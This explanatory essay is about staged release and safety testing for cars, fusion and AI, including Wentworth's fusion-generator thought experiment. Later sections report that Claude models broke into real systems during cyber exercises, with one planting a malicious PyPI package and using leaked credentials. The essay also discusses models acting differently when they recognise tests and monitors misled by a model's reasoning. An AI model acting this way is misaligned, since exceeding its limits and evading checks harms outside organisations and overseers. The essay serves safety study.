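The early stages have to be small enough to limit the harm but large enough to reveal serious problems. If a car is ten times as dangerous as human drivers, it will cause about eight reported injuries in its first million miles, compared with fewer than one for human drivers. It has about a 10% chance of having killed someone by then, so the company can probably detect the problem before anyone dies.

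Smaller differences take longer to find. If a car is 20% worse than human drivers, a regulator who counts injuries will probably notice after about 210 million miles. By then, we would expect about 0.5 more deaths than human drivers would have caused. If the regulator counted only deaths, we would expect 33 extra deaths before they noticed. Counting injuries works only if injuries and deaths rise together, so regulators should also watch for rare events that could be fatal, such as driving fast through a closed lane.

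Staged release also depends on honest reporting, because the operator usually learns of a failure first and may lose money by disclosing it. Before allowing more cars, a regulator needs to know about events like the dragging that Cruise allegedly failed to disclose. Britain's Act lets the government demand data and penalise companies that break the rules. Regulators could go further and require complete reports of crashes, near misses and miles driven before each expansion.

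Someone who doesn't profit from the machine must also be able to stop it quickly. This is fairly easy while a city has a few hundred driverless taxis and other ways to get around. It would be much harder if the city had cut its bus routes and many residents had sold their cars. Because a successful release can make people depend on the machine, regulators should decide at the start what would make them stop it.

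Even a well-run staged release puts more of the risk on the first cities, while later cities get a safer machine. Staged release also works poorly when one accident could kill hundreds of people, which is why airliners need so much evidence of safety before they carry passengers. A fusion plant's operators can make an early accident less harmful by starting with very little tritium.

Some faults appear only in large fleets, like the surge in requests for remote help during San Francisco's power cut. A company could test for this earlier, while only a few cars are on the road, by temporarily reducing the number of remote assistants and measuring how long cars wait for help.

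## Can a design that works as asked hold a danger that no one asked about?

Releasing a machine in stages only helps if its dangers show up while few people have it. In 2020, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth described a fusion reactor whose danger would never show up just from running it. He used this thought experiment, *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, to make an argument about artificial intelligence.

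### A reactor in the garage

Wentworth imagines asking GPT-N, a far more capable successor to the AI model GPT-3, to design a cheap, simple fusion generator that he could build in his garage. He builds the generator, and it powers his house as intended. He puts the plans online, and soon people everywhere have cheap, clean power.

However, anyone who has the design could easily turn it into a thermonuclear bomb. GPT-N would have confirmed this if Wentworth had asked, but he never thought to. With so many people using the design, someone will eventually work out how.

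The story's premise is that a generator can be both useful and easy to convert. This isn't true of the fusion plants companies are planning, whose plasma goes out within seconds of almost any fault. But the argument requires only that some future design, of a generator or anything else, have this property.

Wentworth also assumes that an intelligent, well-meaning person could fail to ask the crucial question. This is plausible because people would use a powerful AI to get designs too complicated to work out themselves, and they are least likely to foresee the dangers of those designs.

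The last premise is that nobody can recall published plans the way a carmaker recalls a car, because readers may have copied them. If a billion people can read the plans and one in 10 million would build a bomb given the chance, there are about 100 people to worry about.

Unlike a rare malfunction or the Patriot's clock error, this danger wouldn't show up however long the generators ran. Suppose a million of them run for ten years without a failure. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that they fail less than once in 3.3 million generator-years. This would be excellent evidence of reliability but no evidence about the bomb, because someone could convert a generator that has never failed.

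Ten years without a bomb wouldn't be very reassuring either. The risk could stay near zero until one person discovered the conversion, and then jump once they posted instructions.

One commenter suggested why an AI that imitates human writing might be especially likely to produce such a design. If 99% of the people who invented a generator like this noticed the danger and kept quiet, every published design would come from the 1% who missed it, and the AI would imitate them.

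### What the critics said

Another commenter objected that nothing is wholly safe. A knife, for example, isn't safe, and nobody gives one to a baby. The likelihood and severity of the harm are what matter, and Wentworth's story doesn't establish the likelihood.

Wentworth replied with the example of a bomber whose levers for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and next to each other. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the landing gear by mistake. The solution was to put a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever. With the original design, some pilot was bound to pull the wrong lever eventually, however careful most of them were.

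He then compared safety to rolling dice. The dice roll once if the designer deals with a problem, but at every use if the designer leaves it to the users. Suppose users have a one in 10,000 chance of overlooking a danger each time they use the machine. Over a million uses, we would expect about 100 such mistakes and could be almost certain of at least one. If the designer has a 10% chance of overlooking the danger, there is a 90% chance that the problem never arises, however many people use the machine.

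This argument is convincing when a single mistake would be a catastrophe. It's less convincing for ordinary accidents, because every copy of the machine contains the designer's mistake. If that mistake would cause harm in more than 1,000 of the million uses, the designer's 10% chance of making it leads to more than 100 harmful uses on average, which is worse than the users' 100 separate mistakes.

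The same critic found this clearer, but still thought Wentworth's conclusion too strong. Accident rates have probably fallen for centuries as people have learned how accidents happen, and they could keep falling towards zero, with help from AI. If the risk of a catastrophe stays at 1% a year, there is a 63% chance of one within a century. If the risk starts at 1% but falls by a tenth every year, the chance that one ever happens is only about 10%.

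I-35W, Concorde and Waymo's recalls fit this pattern to some extent, because engineers studied what went wrong and could change other bridges, aircraft or cars. But people can learn this way only if they can recover from the first accident. After the first bomb built in a garage, everyone would understand the danger, but people could still find the plans online.

A third objection is that the story is about misuse, because GPT-N did what its user wanted and the harm comes from other people who build bombs. The commenter who raised this thought misuse would also need different remedies, such as not publishing the AI model and strictly limiting what the public can do with it.

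A reply elsewhere in the discussion addressed a similar proposal to restrict who can use the AI. Restriction is necessary, because otherwise anyone could ask for plans for a warhead. But it isn't enough, because a small group of careful, well-meaning users could still request a generator, forget to ask whether the design could help someone make a bomb, and publish it. It seems fair to call making the bomb misuse, but the avoidable mistake comes earlier, when someone publishes plans without checking what else they make possible.

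One commenter suggested guarding against that mistake by having the AI establish that the user understands a design's consequences before handing it over. This would move the responsibility from the user to the designer, as Wentworth wants, but it would work only for dangers that the AI had identified.

Other commenters doubted that plans are the main obstacle to building a bomb. A truck driver had built a replica of the Hiroshima bomb from public sources as a hobby, but it wasn't a weapon because it had no uranium core. The scarcity of the core material protected the public. Wentworth's story assumes that the generator is cheap and easy to build, which removes this protection, so the story shows only that such a danger is possible.

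### Problems that trial and error can't fix

Wentworth returned to the generator in 2022, in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. Wentworth thinks that if this works for AI, humanity will probably be fine, so safety researchers should focus on the cases where it doesn't.

Two such cases were already well known. An AI's capabilities might increase so suddenly that the first design has to be right, or an AI might behave well to deceive its testers. Wentworth was more interested in simpler ways for people to miss a problem.

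People who ask for a design may hide its dangers from themselves. Suppose a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers can earn the money by removing the messages without fixing the errors. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train AI models, has the same flaw. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This corrects mistakes the raters notice, but it also favours mistakes they overlook.

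People may also not know what to look for, as with the generator. Wentworth adds the example of a medieval lord who watches a stranger make gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone, which looks to him like a strange ritual. Suppose one AI warns him that the powder will explode, and another assures him that it lets people see distant places. He doesn't know enough to judge which is right, and he could test the claims only by mixing explosives at home.

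Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but decades of exhaust fumes damaged people's brains, a harm too slow for any short laboratory test of an engine to reveal. The parallel with the generator is imperfect, because some people did ask about this danger. Lead was a known poison, and some doctors warned in the 1920s against adding it to petrol, but companies sold the petrol anyway.

Finally, trial and error needs a result that people can measure. Wentworth quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument about a voter called Bob. A campaigner can experiment to find out which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but Bob can't find out by such an experiment whether electing Alice would help create the society he wants.

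Wentworth considers the objection that organisations have always hidden their problems, and humanity has survived. He answers that humanity was hard to wipe out with twentieth-century technology.

The essay is persuasive about where trial and error fails, but it tends to treat the method as either working or not. Engineers can often turn a problem too harmful to experience into smaller ones they can tolerate. ITER's staff plan to do this by raising the plasma current in steps, but they can do so only because they already know about runaway electrons.

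### Four AI models on the real internet

A general AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude, can write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer for hours without supervision. It has no equivalent of a self-driving car's operational design domain, so testers can't even roughly list the situations it will encounter.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which different Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside company. Each model had to retrieve a secret piece of text from a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

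In the worst incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 decided to plant a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. It tried many email providers, looked for a phone number to register with and briefly looked for money to pay for one. After about 1,400 actions, it published the package, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of the systems leaked login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

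Throughout the run, the model's written reasoning mostly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The reasoning in the original run had clearly made that judgment for only about 1% of actions.

Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of behaviour this serious. The company had never tried an exercise with no intended solution within its limits and a mix of signs of simulation and signs of reality. The missing test resembles Wentworth's unasked question. But unlike the generator, the models visibly did something wrong, and Anthropic could then add the test. Its newer models do better on it, which supports the critic who expected people to learn from accidents.

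Finding the incidents took a while, though. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It didn't find the fourth, from January, until August. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a low average rate, but most of those transcripts, like miles driven in an empty car park, offered little opportunity for harm. A model can't attack a real system without a connection to one, and the first stage of the search flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for signs such as public internet addresses. Presumably far fewer also involved a hacking task with no permitted solution. When Anthropic recreated that situation in simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. An automated tester was trying to provoke such behavior, so the real figure is probably lower, but an average over all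 transcripts would still be a poor guide to the risk in such situations.

Anthropic also says that before releasing Mythos 5, it trained two versions, only one of which was given some exercises meant to teach it to respect limits, such as accepting that a task was impossible. The version without these exercises did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. The benefit to users was obvious within days or weeks of use, but the loss of safety was too small for the existing tests to distinguish from chance.

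### Safe because it can't do enough harm

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that act against people's intentions, from "very low" to "low", according to the Japanese technology publisher ITmedia (*Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*). In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument behind the new rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly on the grounds that the models' capabilities were limited, not that Anthropic's training or safeguards were good enough.

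Fusion regulators use the same reasoning. If a model can't cause a catastrophe, nobody needs to know exactly how often it fails to follow its instructions.

The argument is harder to maintain for AI than for fusion, because greater capability is much of what an AI company sells. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated in November that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. So someone has to check the argument again for each new model.

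In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

METR's October review was also less independent than a regulator's would be. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

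### Tests that a model can recognise

A clean record is weaker evidence about an AI model than about most machines, because the model may act differently when its input looks like a test. A car's brakes work the same way on a test track as on a road. When a car does behave differently under test, it is usually because someone designed it to. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. An AI model could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

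Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 tests. By the rule of three, we would be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. But if it recognised 950 of them as tests, only the other 50 are evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect it is being tested, and the upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour then rises to 6%. If it recognised all 1,000, the tests set no upper limit on that rate, and running another million of the same kind wouldn't help. Testers usually don't know how many tests the model recognised. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

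Evidence from the simulated hacking exercise suggests that a model can behave worse when it recognises a test, though people usually worry about the opposite. In every run in which Mythos 5 did severe harm, its reasoning treated either the whole environment or the people and bots in it as fake. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also did severe harm only after describing the environment as simulated, which it was. Such a test might make a model look more dangerous than it is. But a model that is reckless in simulations is still dangerous if it sometimes mistakes the real internet for a simulation.

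The model's stated view of its situation is also a poor guide to what it will do. Anthropic went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The model's reasoning then acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but the model still went ahead in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as before.

That reasoning can also mislead safeguards. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, itself an AI model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions, it flagged about 50%. The model and its monitor had a common-cause failure because both relied on the same false claim that nothing was real.

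### Running the same moment again

Testing is easier in another respect, because people can copy software and rerun it with little effort. Anthropic could restart Mythos 5 from almost any point in the incident, change one line and see what happened. After the crash in Tempe that killed Elaine Herzberg, nobody could repeat the drive with the same operator to see whether an earlier alarm would have saved her.

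For example, its researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were within its limits. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier. When told unambiguously that the target was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it then looked for a simulated way to do so.

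Copies also allow fair comparisons. In the same simulated exercise, Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33%, and Opus 5 in 31%. If a later model completed 3,000 runs without severe harm, we could be 95% confident that its rate in that exercise was below one in 1,000. Those runs would mostly take computing power, whereas a comparable test with cars could take years.

Researchers can build a dangerous copy on purpose to check that a test works. Anthropic simulated an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and none of its eight released models carried it out. A version of Claude that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks attacked in 38% of runs. This shows that the test can provoke an attack; if it couldn't, the results for the released models would mean little.

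Self-driving software is also easy to copy, but testing it requires simulating roads, weather and sensors. An AI model that works through text needs a much simpler simulation, although text written by another AI may reveal that the situation isn't real. Running one exercise 3,000 times still tests only one kind of situation, just as a power cut that affects 1,000 cars in the same city is still only one power cut.

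Cheap copies of an AI could help with Wentworth's generator too. A company could automatically ask its AI the same list of questions about every new design, including whether someone could turn it into a weapon. GPT-N would have answered that last question truthfully, but a less honest model might not. The list would also miss any danger that nobody had thought to include.
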